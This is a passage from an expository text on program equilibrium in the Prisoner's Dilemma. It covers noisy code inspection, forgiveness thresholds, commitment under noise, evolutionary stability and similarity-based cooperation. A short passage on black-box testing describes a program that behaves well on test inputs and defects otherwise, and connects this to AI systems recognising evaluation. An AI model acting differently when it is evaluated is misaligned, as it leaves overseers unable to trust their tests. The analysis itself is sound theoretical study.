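Average payoffs also don't depend on whether the readings are independent. With independent readings and p = 0.05, both programs cooperate 90.25% of the time, exactly one defects 9.5% of the time, and both defect 0.25% of the time. If the two programs always got the same reading, both would cooperate 95% of the time and both would defect 5% of the time. The average payoff is 4.80 in both cases, because in the base game the effect of one player's action on payoffs doesn't depend on the other's action. In games without this property, correlation between the readings can raise or lower average payoffs.

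### The price of forgiving a bad reading

The unforgiving code punishes more than necessary when q is well above the threshold. Block and Levine don't consider a more forgiving version, but a short extension of their calculation covers it.

Let λ be the probability that a program defects after a bad reading, so that its generosity g is 1 − λ. If both players use this rule, each program defects with probability λp and each player averages 5 − 4λp. A player who always defects meets defection with probability λq and averages 6 − 5λq. Defection doesn't pay if

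λ(5q − 4p) ≥ 1,

so the smallest λ that deters it is

**λ = 1/(5q − 4p).**

At this value, each player averages

**5 − 4p/(5q − 4p).**

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, a program needs to defect after only about 43% of bad readings (λ ≈ 0.43). Defecting this often, instead of after every bad reading, raises the average payoff from 4.80 to 4.91. At this λ a player is indifferent between following the rule and defecting, and a slightly larger λ makes him strictly prefer to follow it.

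| p | q | Payoff with no forgiveness | Greatest safe generosity | Payoff at that generosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.78 | 4.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.80 | 0.57 | 4.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.60 | 0.62 | 4.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.20 | 0.17 | 4.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | no cooperation | – | – |

As long as the detection rate is above the threshold, it has no effect on the payoff of the unforgiving code. Once programs can forgive, better detection raises payoffs because the players can deter defection with fewer punishments.

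With perfect readings, the greatest safe generosity is 0.8, the same as the limit for patient players in the repeated game. In both games, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and the other player's retaliation lowers it by 5, so retaliation deters defection if its probability is at least 1/5. Retaliation comes a round later in the repeated game, but this makes no difference to a very patient player.

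The two limits diverge when readings are noisy. In the repeated game, the condition for very patient players was 5(1 − g)(q − p) ≥ 1. The program game's condition is slightly easier to meet, and it is possible to write it as

5λ(q − p) ≥ 1 − λp.

The left-hand side is what a defector loses because the other program is more likely to retaliate. The right-hand side is what it gains by never cooperating. This gain is a little less than 1 because a program that follows the rule also avoids the loss from cooperating now and then, when it defects after a false alarm. For the same reason, the payoff of 4.91 is slightly above 4.89, the best payoff from joint punishment in the repeated game with the same p and q.

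### What changes when there is only one round

A defector in a repeated game gets his 6 before he is punished, so punishment deters him only if he cares enough about the future. In the program game, the other program responds in the same round. If it gets a bad reading and defects, the defector gets 1 instead of 6. The threshold for q therefore contains no discount factor, and the code deters even a player who cares only about the current round.

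The disadvantage is that the punishment can't be larger than one defection. Suppose p is 0 and q is only 0.1. In the repeated game, players with δ of at least 0.71 could still average 5 by threatening to defect for many rounds. In the program game, a defector averages 5.5 against the unforgiving code, more than the 5 he would get by following it, and no harsher code is available.

The single round also limits what players can do about false alarms. In a repeated game, patient players can bring the average payoff close to 5 by judging signals in batches or by shifting payoffs between themselves in later rounds. Programs that meet only once can do neither, so a loss of 4p/(5q − 4p) remains. For small p, this loss is roughly proportional to p. At q = 0.5, halving the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts the loss from 0.087 to 0.042, and only a better reading can reduce it further.

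Transfers within the single round would not help, because every defection reduces the players' combined payoff by 4.

### Intentions that leak

A program may also learn nothing from a reading, which is different from getting a good reading. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, study players who talk before they play and may give away their strategies. Each player learns the other's true strategy with some probability and otherwise learns nothing. In the notation used so far, the detection rate q is the probability of a leak, and p is 0 because nobody ever gets a false reading.

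Under their cooperative strategy, called "nice", a player cooperates with anyone he recognises as nice and defects against anyone he recognises as something else. If he learns nothing, he cooperates with a fixed probability h. As in the other models of this kind, a player can't change his strategy after choosing it.

In Bachi and colleagues' example, which has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, nice players can always cooperate if q is at least 1/3. Their general formula gives a threshold of 1/5 for the base game, as does Block and Levine's formula when p is 0. When q is at or above the threshold, h can be 1, so a nice player cooperates unless he has discovered that the other player isn't nice.

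Below the threshold, the two models give different results. In Block and Levine's example with p = 0 and q = 0.1, no rule based on a good or bad reading can sustain any cooperation. In the model of Bachi and colleagues, nice players can still cooperate some of the time. A nice player cooperates with another nice player with probability q + (1 − q)h, but with a defector only with probability (1 − q)h, since he must have learned nothing. Defection doesn't pay if

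4[q + (1 − q)h] ≥ 5(1 − q)h,

which allows (1 − q)h to be as high as 4q. Each nice player can then cooperate with probability 5q. At q = 0.1 this is half the time, and the players average 3.

Partial cooperation is possible because a nice player sometimes knows for certain that he is facing another nice player and can reward him with cooperation that no defector ever receives. In Block and Levine's example with p = 0, a good reading may come from a player who follows the code or from an undetected cheat, so a player cannot reserve cooperation for those who follow the code.

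Bachi and colleagues also prove that when leaks are independent, raising the leak probability never removes an equilibrium payoff. A player who learns the other's strategy can act some of the time as if he had learned nothing, so the players can reproduce whatever happened at the lower probability, and defectors gain nothing from the change.

Several studies have looked at people who talk before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. In experiments that Robert Frank reported, players who had talked for 30 minutes predicted each other's choices quite accurately, and about 84% of them chose the same action they expected from the other player. When players talked for only 10 minutes, they predicted less accurately and cooperated less often. On a television show with a similar game, contestants cooperated 42% of the time, and both cooperated in 21% of cases, compared with an expected 17.6% if their choices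 had been independent.

This fits the idea that intentions leak, but people who have talked for half an hour may also care more about one another, as Bao and colleagues suspected of their players. These players were also not bound to a strategy, so someone who was sure that the other would cooperate could still have earned more by defecting.

In a later paper, which Block and Levine discuss, the same three economists consider players who choose to deceive and may give themselves away. The set of achievable payoffs may grow if deception itself reduces the deceiver's payoff by enough. Block and Levine point out that this model still has no false alarms, since nobody mistakes an honest player for a liar.

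### Does slight noise destroy commitment?

A well-known result seems to cast doubt on all of these equilibria. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considers a player who gains by committing to an action before another player moves. He finds that even slight noise in the second player's observation eliminates this advantage.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, show why with a game whose payoffs resemble those of two firms that sell the same good. The first firm, the leader, can expand its output or hold it at the normal level. The second, the follower, can yield by producing less or hold its own output. The leader's payoff is listed first.

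| | Follower yields | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader holds because holding is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower then holds too, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, the leader can get 4.80 by expanding, because the follower's best reply is then to yield. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome.

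Now suppose that the follower's signal is wrong 1% of the time, and that he is certain the leader has expanded. If he receives a signal that the leader held, he concludes that it is wrong and yields anyway. But if he yields whatever the signal, the leader gains by holding, which gives him 6.40. So the leader can't expand in any equilibrium in pure strategies, that is, one in which neither player randomises. The only such equilibrium is the one from the game without commitment, in which both hold and the follower ignores the signal. Private signals were useless in the repeated game for the same reason.

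van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when noise is small. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader expands with probability 0.99. A signal that he held is then as likely to be true as false, since both he and the signal deviate 1% of the time. This leaves the follower indifferent, and he yields after about 49% of such signals, which in turn makes the leader willing to randomise. The leader averages 4.78, only slightly less than with perfect observation. With 10% noise he averages 4.60.

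*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with several leaders and followers. Apart from special cases, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

The mixed equilibrium depends on the same kind of indifference as the belief-free equilibria in repeated games, which raises the question of whether players would find it. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) analysed Bagwell's example with many models of learning and evolution and found that almost all of them admit the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage.

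In Huck and Müller's experiment, by contrast, experience moved players away from Bagwell's pure equilibrium, in which no leader expands. They divided 120 students in Berlin into three groups of 40, with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise. Half of each group were leaders and half were followers, and each student played five rounds, always with a new partner. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who expanded rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14.

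However, after a signal that the leader had held, the followers yielded less often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. They yielded in 4 of 18 cases with 1% noise, compared with a predicted 49%, and in 7 of 48 cases with 10% noise, compared with a predicted 37.5%. They mostly believed the signal, which was sensible because many leaders really had held, especially in the early rounds. Bagwell's argument requires the follower to be certain of what the leader will do, and real followers don't have that certainty.

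*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, commitment also loses its value if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action. The follower has no reason to pay if he already knows what he will find. Allowing for some irrationality in the players' choices restores the value of commitment. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second player in a contest buy a more or less precise signal, and finds a mixed equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value.

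### Why bound programs escape the argument

Bagwell's follower chooses his action after seeing the signal and is free to ignore it. In Block and Levine's model, the response to a bad reading is written into the program before the reading arrives, so the program carries it out even though every bad reading in equilibrium is a false alarm.

Advance commitment alone does not stop the player from ignoring the reading, because he could have submitted a program that ignores it. He is deterred because such a program is different code, so the other program gets a bad reading about it with probability q instead of p. Bagwell's leader, in contrast, observes nothing about how the follower will respond to signals, so a follower who ignores them suffers no penalty.

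The same point answers the objection about inspection costs. Suppose each inspection subtracts k from a player's payoff. A player who follows the cooperative code averages 5 − 4p − k, while one who submits a program that always defects skips the inspection and averages 6 − 5q. The code remains an equilibrium if k is no more than 5q − 4p − 1, which is 1.3 when p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. This assumes that a program that skips the inspection is as likely to get a bad reading as any other deviation.

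If a program may instead choose its best reply after seeing the reading, it would always defect in the base game, because defection strictly dominates cooperation. Cooperation would then fail even with perfect readings, and mixed strategies would not help. In games where the best reply depends on what the other player does, perfect readings could make a commitment valuable. Slight noise would then raise the problem that Bagwell found, which mixed equilibria partly solve.

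The commitment addresses a different problem in each setting. In a repeated game with private signals, the problem is getting players to punish after a bad signal. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would willingly defect after a bad reading, so the problem is getting him to cooperate after a good one.

### Which codes survive imitation

Mutual defection is an equilibrium even when the cooperative code is one too. Levine and Pesendorfer use an evolutionary model to find out which of the two a population would settle on.

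Players meet in random pairs, and one player at a time may change his strategy. He usually switches to the strategy in current use that earns the most. Occasionally he copies a player at random, and very rarely he picks any strategy at random, even one that nobody uses. New strategies appear so seldom that the whole population usually uses a single strategy, and a new strategy typically competes against it alone. Levine and Pesendorfer prove that if a strategy beats every rival one at a time, a large population almost always uses it in the long run. A strategy beats a rival if it earns more whenever at least half of the population uses it and the rest use the rival.

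With perfect recognition, the only long-run outcome is full cooperation, which is efficient, whereas a folk theorem permits almost any outcome. The successful strategy cooperates with copies of itself and treats all others in whatever way most improves its own payoff relative to theirs. In the base game this means defecting against them. There may still be short periods of conflict when two versions of the strategy differ in some irrelevant detail, because they don't recognise each other and so defect until one of them has taken over.

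Imperfect recognition makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose that all strategies are equally easy to recognise, with the same p and q, and that half of the population uses the unforgiving code while half always defects. A player with the unforgiving code averages

1 + 5(1 − p)/2 − (2 − p − q)/2,

because only his own kind cooperate with him, while he sometimes cooperates with defectors by mistake. A defector averages 1 + 5(1 − q)/2. The code earns more if

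q > 1/3 + 2p/3.

This is a stricter condition than Block and Levine's. With p = 0.05, cooperation is an equilibrium when q is at least 0.24, but it survives in the long run only when q is above about 0.37. Between these values, a single defector does worse than the cooperators around it, but a population that always defects is harder to displace. When q is below 0.37, everyone eventually defects, as in the base game without readings.

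The forgiving code doesn't survive in this model either. Suppose that half of the population uses the unforgiving code and half uses the code that forgives 57% of bad readings, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. Each code treats the other as a different program. The unforgiving players average 4.61 and the forgiving ones 3.82, because the unforgiving players retaliate more often, and each retaliation raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 5. The unforgiving code eventually takes over, and the population averages 4.80, although a more forgiving equilibrium would give everyone 4.91. Generosity spread in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations because it ended long feuds, but programs that meet only once don't have long feuds.

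Levine and Pesendorfer attribute the loss to the successful strategy responding to a reading as if half the population were using a different strategy. In fact, almost everyone uses the same strategy most of the time, and nearly all bad readings are false alarms. The players still punish one another after bad readings because a strategy that didn't would have lost to some rival strategy.

The result can be even worse than mutual defection. One of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples adds a hostile action that lowers both players' payoffs. With very reliable readings, players cooperate after a good reading and are hostile after a bad one. With very unreliable readings, they are neither cooperative nor hostile. In an intermediate case, they don't cooperate after a good reading but are still hostile after a bad one.

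Adding an attack to the base game can reproduce this case. Suppose attacking instead of defecting lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and the other player's by 5. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.3, the detection rate is too low for cooperation to survive. Attacking after a bad reading survives, because bad readings are six times as common between players with different strategies as between players with the same one, so the attacks fall mainly on rivals. Once the rivals have gone, players defect after good readings and attack after false alarms. They average 0.70, less than the 1 they would get if everyone ignored the readings.

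These predictions describe a very long run. A new strategy appears through one rare innovation. If the established strategy beats it, the new one can take over only after random imitation spreads it to at least about half of the population. In a large population, this could take far longer than any real set of players or programs would stay the same. Block and Levine's weaker condition may therefore be more useful for players who already expect each other to cooperate.

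A strategy that disguises itself is a more immediate threat to cooperation. So far, every deviation has had the same chance of being noticed, but Levine and Pesendorfer also consider a strategy that others can't distinguish from their own kind. It learns nothing about the other players and always takes the action that least reduces its own payoff, which in the base game is to defect. Players who use the cooperative code read it as bad only with probability p, so it averages 6 − 5p against them. When p = 0.05, that is 5.75, while they average 4.80 among themselves. Once such a strategy is available, everyone defects in the long run.

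The general result is that a strategy prevails if it has what Levine and Pesendorfer call informational dominance and makes the best use of its readings of rivals. A strategy has this property if, in a contest with any single rival, its readings of the rival are at least as informative as the rival's readings of it. A perfectly disguised strategy is informationally dominant even if it can't read any rival, because no rival can read it either. Cooperation therefore depends on the detection rate for the best-disguised program a player could submit, which may be much lower than the rate for a typical deviation.

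## What an inspection can and cannot reveal

A perfectly disguised program destroys cooperation because inspection cannot distinguish it from the agreed one. The folk theorem for public signals rules out this problem with its rank conditions, which require that every deviation change the signals and that deviations by different players change them in different ways. Inspecting code makes it easy to identify who deviated, but it is much harder to ensure that every deviation is detectable.

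### Who deviated

In a repeated game, it can be hard to identify who deviated. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, note that a trigger strategy against one player works only if the deviator's identity becomes common knowledge among the others. For games on finite graphs, they show that no algorithm can in general construct strategies that find the deviator if the players can't observe the state of the game, but that one exists if they observe the state perfectly and only the moves imperfectly. Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Deviator*, prove that an outside observer can identify a player whose deviation keeps the game from reaching its target, but their observer sees an infinite sequence of outcomes.

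A program game avoids this difficulty because each reading concerns a particular program. If Column's program gets a bad reading of Row's code, Row is the suspect. In Block and Levine's model, however, a reading shows only whether two codes match. That is enough for two players, since each knows whether he follows the agreed code, but a third party who saw the same reading would not know which of them had deviated.

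With more than two players, those who detect a deviation may need others to help punish it. Block and Levine let players announce violations before they act. But a deviator who expects to be exposed can accuse his accuser, and the others can't tell who is lying. Block and Levine solve this by assuming that if Column can detect Row's deviations, Row can't detect Column's, and that everyone knows this. When the two accuse each other, Row must be the liar. If readings are perfectly accurate, any combination of actions that gives every player more than his minimax payoff can then be an equilibrium outcome.

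Knowing who deviated is less useful to programs than to players in a repeated game, because programs that interact only once have no later rounds in which to shift payoffs from the suspect to the other player.

### Why full rank is out of reach

In the repeated base game, a player who is supposed to cooperate can deviate in any round only by defecting, so a single comparison between p and q covers every deviation. In the program game, a deviator can submit any program. A programming language with 50 possible statements would allow about 10³⁴ different 20-line programs.

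No reading can tell all programs apart, which Block and Levine explain by counting. A program must specify an action for each reading it might receive, so with two actions and m possible readings there are 2ᵐ different rules, which is always more than m. A good-or-bad reading gives a matrix with two columns and more than two rows, one for each possible program. Its rank is at most 2, so individual full rank fails.

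Cooperation requires less than full rank. Suppose Column uses the unforgiving code and Row submits a program that cooperates less often than the agreed one. If Row's probability of cooperating falls by r, he gains r. If his probability of getting a bad reading rises by s, he loses 5s. The deviation doesn't pay if

**5s ≥ r.**

The risk of a bad reading must therefore rise by at least one fifth of the drop in the probability of cooperating. For a program that always defects, this is the threshold on q from the previous section. A deviation that doesn't change how a program acts can harmlessly go unnoticed.

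The condition has to hold for every program a player could submit, including those that read almost like the agreed one. Block and Levine argue that writing such a look-alike is "not costless", because it takes memory and skill, and that players with equal abilities have little reason to try. In the base game, a perfectly disguised defector averages 6 − 5p against the unforgiving code, which is 1 − p more than he would get by following it. A disguise that reduces his payoff by a full point is therefore never worthwhile, but one that reduces it by less may be. Block and Levine note that skilled programmers could hide in their code a meaningless passage that never runs, and use it to recognise one another without less skilled players noticing.

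### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a precise condition under which inspection achieves nothing. They consider cases where players know something about each other's programs but can't read them in full. For example, a player may be able to query an AI model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company built it.

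In the model, both players choose from a finite set of programs, Σ. Each program receives a belief rather than the opponent's code. The belief is a list of probabilities for the programs the opponent might have submitted, and a *transparency map* τ determines it. If Row submits program π, Column's program receives the belief τ(π). At one extreme, τ(π) always gives probability 1 to π, and the result is the ordinary program game with perfect readings. At the other extreme, τ(π) is the same for every π, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

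Row has *undetectable deviations* if the following holds for every program π he might submit, every belief μ his program might receive, and every action x. There is another program ρ in Σ such that

1. τ(ρ) = τ(π), so that Column's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π, and
2. ρ plays x when it receives μ.

Row has undetectable deviations if he can make his program do whatever he likes without changing what Column's program observes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

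To prove this, let μ be the belief that Row's program receives in any given pure program equilibrium, and let x be a best reply to the action that Column's program plays. By assumption, Row could submit a program ρ that looks the same as his equilibrium program and plays x after μ. Column's program would receive the same belief as before and so play the same action, giving Row the highest payoff available against it. Since Row can't gain by deviating from an equilibrium, his original action must already have been a best reply. The same argument applies to Column, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

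The converse uses programs that ignore their input. Given a pure Nash equilibrium of the base game, each player submits a program that always plays his equilibrium action. A player who submits a different program can change only his own action, which can't raise his payoff because the other program still plays its equilibrium action.

In the base game, both players defect in every pure equilibrium if at least one of them has undetectable deviations. If Row has them, the proof shows that he must defect in every such equilibrium. Column would then get 0 by cooperating but could guarantee himself at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects, so Column defects too. This holds even if Column's code is completely open.

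Undetectable deviations require a coarse map from programs to beliefs. For each belief Column's program might receive about Row, at least one program that cooperates and one that defects must produce that belief, given what Row's program has received. In the base game, there can therefore be at most half as many distinct beliefs as programs. If every program produces a different belief, undetectable deviations don't exist.

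Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, where Column learns only how Row's program behaves on a set of test inputs. Row can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Testing deters this only if the program can't tell the tests from the real interaction. They connect this to a concern about AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

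The definition requires a hidden substitute for every program, which is more than the proof uses. Cooperation already fails if the program the players agreed on has one. But cooperation can survive even if an inspection shows only whether the opponent's code is one particular text, and so can't distinguish any of the other programs from each other. If that text is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, two players who submit it are in equilibrium, as with Howard's and Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs.

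The transparency map is deterministic, so a given program always produces the same belief. If we call the belief about the agreed program good and all other beliefs bad, the false-alarm rate p is 0 and the detection rate q is 0 or 1, depending on the deviation. The model therefore describes coarse information but not random error, whereas Block and Levine's example has random errors but treats all deviations as equally visible.

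Even a belief that looks vague can be enough to identify the opponent. In the maps that Duclaux and colleagues use in their experiments, the belief gives the highest probability to the opponent's actual program unless it is completely uninformative. Each program in the set then produces a different belief, so a sufficiently sophisticated program could identify its opponent exactly. The theorem doesn't apply to these maps, and whether cooperation succeeds depends on how the programs use their beliefs.

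With random errors, the theorem's argument still works for the base game if some substitute program always defects but produces each reading with the same probability as the agreed program. But a deviation can now be profitable without being completely hidden, as long as its detection rate is below the threshold.

### Comparing lines at random

Random errors can come from the inspection method itself. Block and Levine suggest that a program with limited resources could compare randomly chosen lines of the two codes instead of all of them. They note that this always has some chance of detecting a difference but don't work out how many lines are enough, though the calculation is simple in the base game.

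Suppose the agreed program has N lines and the inspecting program compares k of them, chosen at random. It reports a bad reading if any of them differ. If the comparison itself is free of errors, p is 0. A deviator who changes a single line gets a bad reading with probability

q = k/N.

When p is 0, cooperation requires q to be at least 1/5, so the program must read at least a fifth of the lines if the deviator changes only one. If the deviator had to change 10 lines out of 100, reading three would be enough, since the probability that at least one of them differs is 0.27.

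Changing one line is often enough to stop a program from cooperating. Block and Levine print a 12-line program that compares two files and outputs 1 ("cooperate") if they match and 0 otherwise. Changing the 1 in the second-to-last line to 0 makes the program never cooperate. To deter this change, an inspecting program would have to read three of the 12 lines.

The choice of lines must be unpredictable. If the deviator knew which lines the other program would read, he could change a different one and escape detection, even if the program read many lines. If any line could hide a defection, it is best to check each with equal probability, because a deviator would otherwise change the line least likely to be checked. If only a few lines can affect the action, the program can check only those. With five such lines, reading one at random detects a change to one of them with probability q = 1/5.

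Now suppose that the comparison sometimes goes wrong. Each time the program compares two identical lines, it wrongly sees a difference with probability e, independently of the other lines. (To keep the calculation simple, it never overlooks a real difference.) The false-alarm rate is then

p = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ,

which is roughly ke when errors are rare. A deviator who changes one line escapes only if the program doesn't read that line and makes no error on the others, so

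q = 1 − (1 − k/N)(1 − e)ᵏ.

The errors don't change the number of lines the program has to read. A player who follows the unforgiving code averages 1 + 4(1 − p), and one who changes a line to defect averages 1 + 5(1 − k/N)(1 − p). The errors lower the deviator's payoff too, because they also make the other program defect against him. The factor 1 − p therefore cancels when the two payoffs are compared, and k/N must still be at least 1/5.

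However, they make cooperation much less valuable. The following values are for a program of 100 lines.

| Lines read | p with e = 0.1% | Average payoff | p with e = 1% | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 4.92 | 18.2% | 4.27 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.80 | 39.5% | 3.42 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.62 | 63.4% | 2.46 |

*Average payoff when both players use the unforgiving code.*

Reading more lines than necessary lowers the payoff, because each extra line could cause a false alarm. Longer programs have the same problem. With 1,000 lines and an error rate of 0.1%, the program must read 200 lines, and p is again about 18%.

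Forgiveness offsets the extra false alarms from reading more lines, but the players do no better than if their programs read fewer. With e = 0.1%, a program that reads all 100 lines needs to defect after only about 22% of bad readings. The players then average 4.92, the same as when their programs read 20 lines and defect after every bad reading.

### Reading the same code again

It is better to use additional reading to check the same lines again. Suppose e is 1% and the program compares each of the 100 lines twice, counting a line as different only if both comparisons show a difference. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01% per line and from 63% to 1% across all 100 lines. The average payoff rises from 2.46 to 4.96.

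The same method works for readings of any kind. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, players who use the unforgiving code average 4.80. If each program takes two independent readings and defects only if both are bad, p falls to 0.0025 and q to 0.25. That q is still above the threshold, and the players average 4.99. If each program took three readings and defected only if all three were bad, q would fall to 0.125 and players would gain by deviating.

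Reading a program's code repeatedly resembles collecting a batch of signals in a repeated game, except that each signal in the game concerns a different move. A single defection in a batch of two therefore raises the probability of punishment only from p² to pq, or from 0.0025 to 0.025 in this example. A program's code doesn't change between readings, so a deviation affects every reading, and two readings raise the probability of punishment from p² to q², or 0.25.

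Batches also require patient players. A program can take all its readings before the only round, so a player who cares only about that round benefits as much from them as a patient player does.

Enough independent readings can support cooperation even when a single one is too inaccurate, as it is with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3. Out of 100 such readings, an average of 20 are bad if the other program follows the rule and 30 if it doesn't. If a program defects when at least 30 are bad, its false-alarm rate is about 1%, its detection rate is about 54%, and the players average 4.96. With a cutoff of 25, the false-alarm rate would be 13%, the detection rate 89%, and the average payoff 4.47. As in a repeated game, the players do better with a test that misses many deviations than with one that catches most of them but raises more false alarms.

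The readings may still cost too much. When the programs take two readings with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5 and defect only if both are bad, the total cost of inspection can be at most 0.24. Above that, a player would do better to skip the inspection and defect. With one reading, the limit was 1.3, because a single bad reading was enough to trigger defection, which made deviation less attractive.

Taking more readings does not remove an error that all the readings share. Suppose that in 5% of meetings some feature of the agreed program makes every reading bad, and that in 30% of meetings with a deviator his disguise makes every reading good. More readings can then remove the independent errors, but p can't fall below 0.05 and q can't rise above 0.7. If a disguise makes every reading good in more than 80% of meetings with a deviator, q stays below 1/5, and no number of readings can sustain cooperation.

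When the transparency map is deterministic, inspecting the same code again produces the same belief, so a second inspection adds nothing. Repeating black-box tests also adds nothing if a deviator has learned to recognise them. The tests wouldn't reveal what his program does outside them, though a different kind of inspection might.

### A signal of similarity

So far, a reading has shown whether two programs match. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) instead have each player submit a policy, and each policy receives one possibly noisy number that measures how differently the two policies make the present decision. A mediator who wants the players to cooperate could provide this number, or the players might notice that their policies come from the same code base.

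In the main example, each player can choose only a threshold, and his policy cooperates if the measured difference between the two policies is no greater than that threshold. The true difference is the distance between the two thresholds. Each policy receives this distance plus its own random error, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The payoffs in the example depend on a number G, and G = 5 gives the base game. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the true difference is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. If Row lowers his threshold by a small amount d, the true difference becomes d, and Column's policy cooperates with probability 1 − d. Row's policy receives the same difference but has a lower threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2d. Row gains 2d by cooperating less and loses 5d because Column cooperates less.

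| Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 4.7 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | never | 50% | 3.5 |
| 0 | never | never | 1 |

*Column's threshold is 1 throughout.*

The condition 5s ≥ r holds at every step, because the chance that Column defects rises at least half as fast as Row's cooperation falls. Raising the threshold doesn't help Row either, since he already cooperates all the time and a higher threshold would only make the policies less similar.

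Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium despite the noise, but so is any common threshold between 0 and 1. At 0.6, for example, both policies cooperate 60% of the time and the players average 3.4. Thresholds above 1 are too tolerant. If both players chose 1.5, Row could lower his to 1 and cooperate only half the time while Column still cooperated with certainty, and Row would average 5.5.

The amount of noise makes no difference in this example. If the errors are ten times as large, the players can choose thresholds ten times as large, and all the probabilities stay the same. This is because a player can change what his policy does only by moving its threshold, and he has to move it further when errors are larger. In ordinary code, however, changing one line can turn a cooperative program into one that always defects, so a measure based on the text may show only a slight difference between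 the two programs.

The shape of the noise matters. If the errors have no upper limit, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium. Only a policy that cooperates whatever it sees would never react to an error, and the best reply to that policy is to defect. The players can still come close to full cooperation in the base game if the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0. When both set their thresholds 2.4 standard deviations above 0, neither gains by changing his threshold, both cooperate about 99% of the time, and their average payoff is 4.97. When cooperation is less valuable, they can cooperate much less. With G = 2, the thresholds can't be above the most likely value of the error, so under normal noise the policies cooperate at most half the time.

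Oesterheld and colleagues also consider noise that comes from manipulation. Each player tries to make the other's policy receive a difference of 0. If he fails, the other policy receives the usual noisy number, with no sign of the attempt. Larger thresholds can't compensate for this. In the base game, a player who always defects gains 1 when both thresholds are 1, and loses 5 whenever his manipulation fails. Full cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium only if manipulation fails at least one time in five, the same detection rate that Block and Levine's code requires when there are no false alarms.

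The paper's folk theorem shows that a little information is enough if it is the right information. For any outcome, possibly with randomisation, that gives each player at least his minimax payoff, a measure of difference with only two values can make that outcome an equilibrium. The measure is 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 if either submits anything else. Each agreed policy plays its part of the outcome when the measure is 0 and holds the other player to his minimax payoff when it is 1. No equilibrium can give a player less than his minimax payoff, because he could always submit a policy that ignores the measure and guarantees him that payoff.

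Two policies that receive a single digit can thus reach the same outcomes as programs that read each other's full code. But the theorem uses a measure that is chosen to suit the outcome and detects every deviation without error. It doesn't show that a measure available in practice would be as accurate, or how much noise such a measure could tolerate.

Because the measure can be anything, the theorem also allows very unequal outcomes, such as the one in which Column always cooperates and Row does so half the time. Oesterheld and colleagues show that more natural measures rule these out. Their uniqueness theorem applies to symmetric games, such as the base game, in which each action has a fixed effect on each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The measure must treat the two players alike and tend to be lowest between exact copies. It must also let a player make his policy look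 as different as possible while still playing almost any strategy he likes. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

If the players' readings differ in quality, the outcome can be unequal again, and the player with the worse information can earn more. Suppose Row's policy always recognises a copy of itself, while Column's mistakes a copy for a different policy 5% of the time. Column's policy then defects by mistake in 5% of meetings, and Row's never does. Column averages 5.05 and Row 4.75.

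## Models that combine observed behaviour with inspection

A program can compare its text with another program's to see whether they are the same, or it can run the other program and watch the result. Players can also look at how a stranger has treated other people, or combine a reading of a partner's code with the moves they observe. These models bring back some features of the repeated game, including long feuds, that seemed not to apply to a single meeting.

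### Programs that run each other

Suppose Column's program runs Row's program and copies the result. This would work if Column submitted his program first, because Row would then gain by submitting a program that cooperates. It fails if both players submit this program at the same time, because Column's program runs Row's, which runs Column's again, and so on forever.

The ε-grounded Fair Bot, from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), avoids the endless loop by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

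When two of these programs meet, each program in the chain stops it with probability ε. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and the others copy that result, so both players cooperate with certainty.

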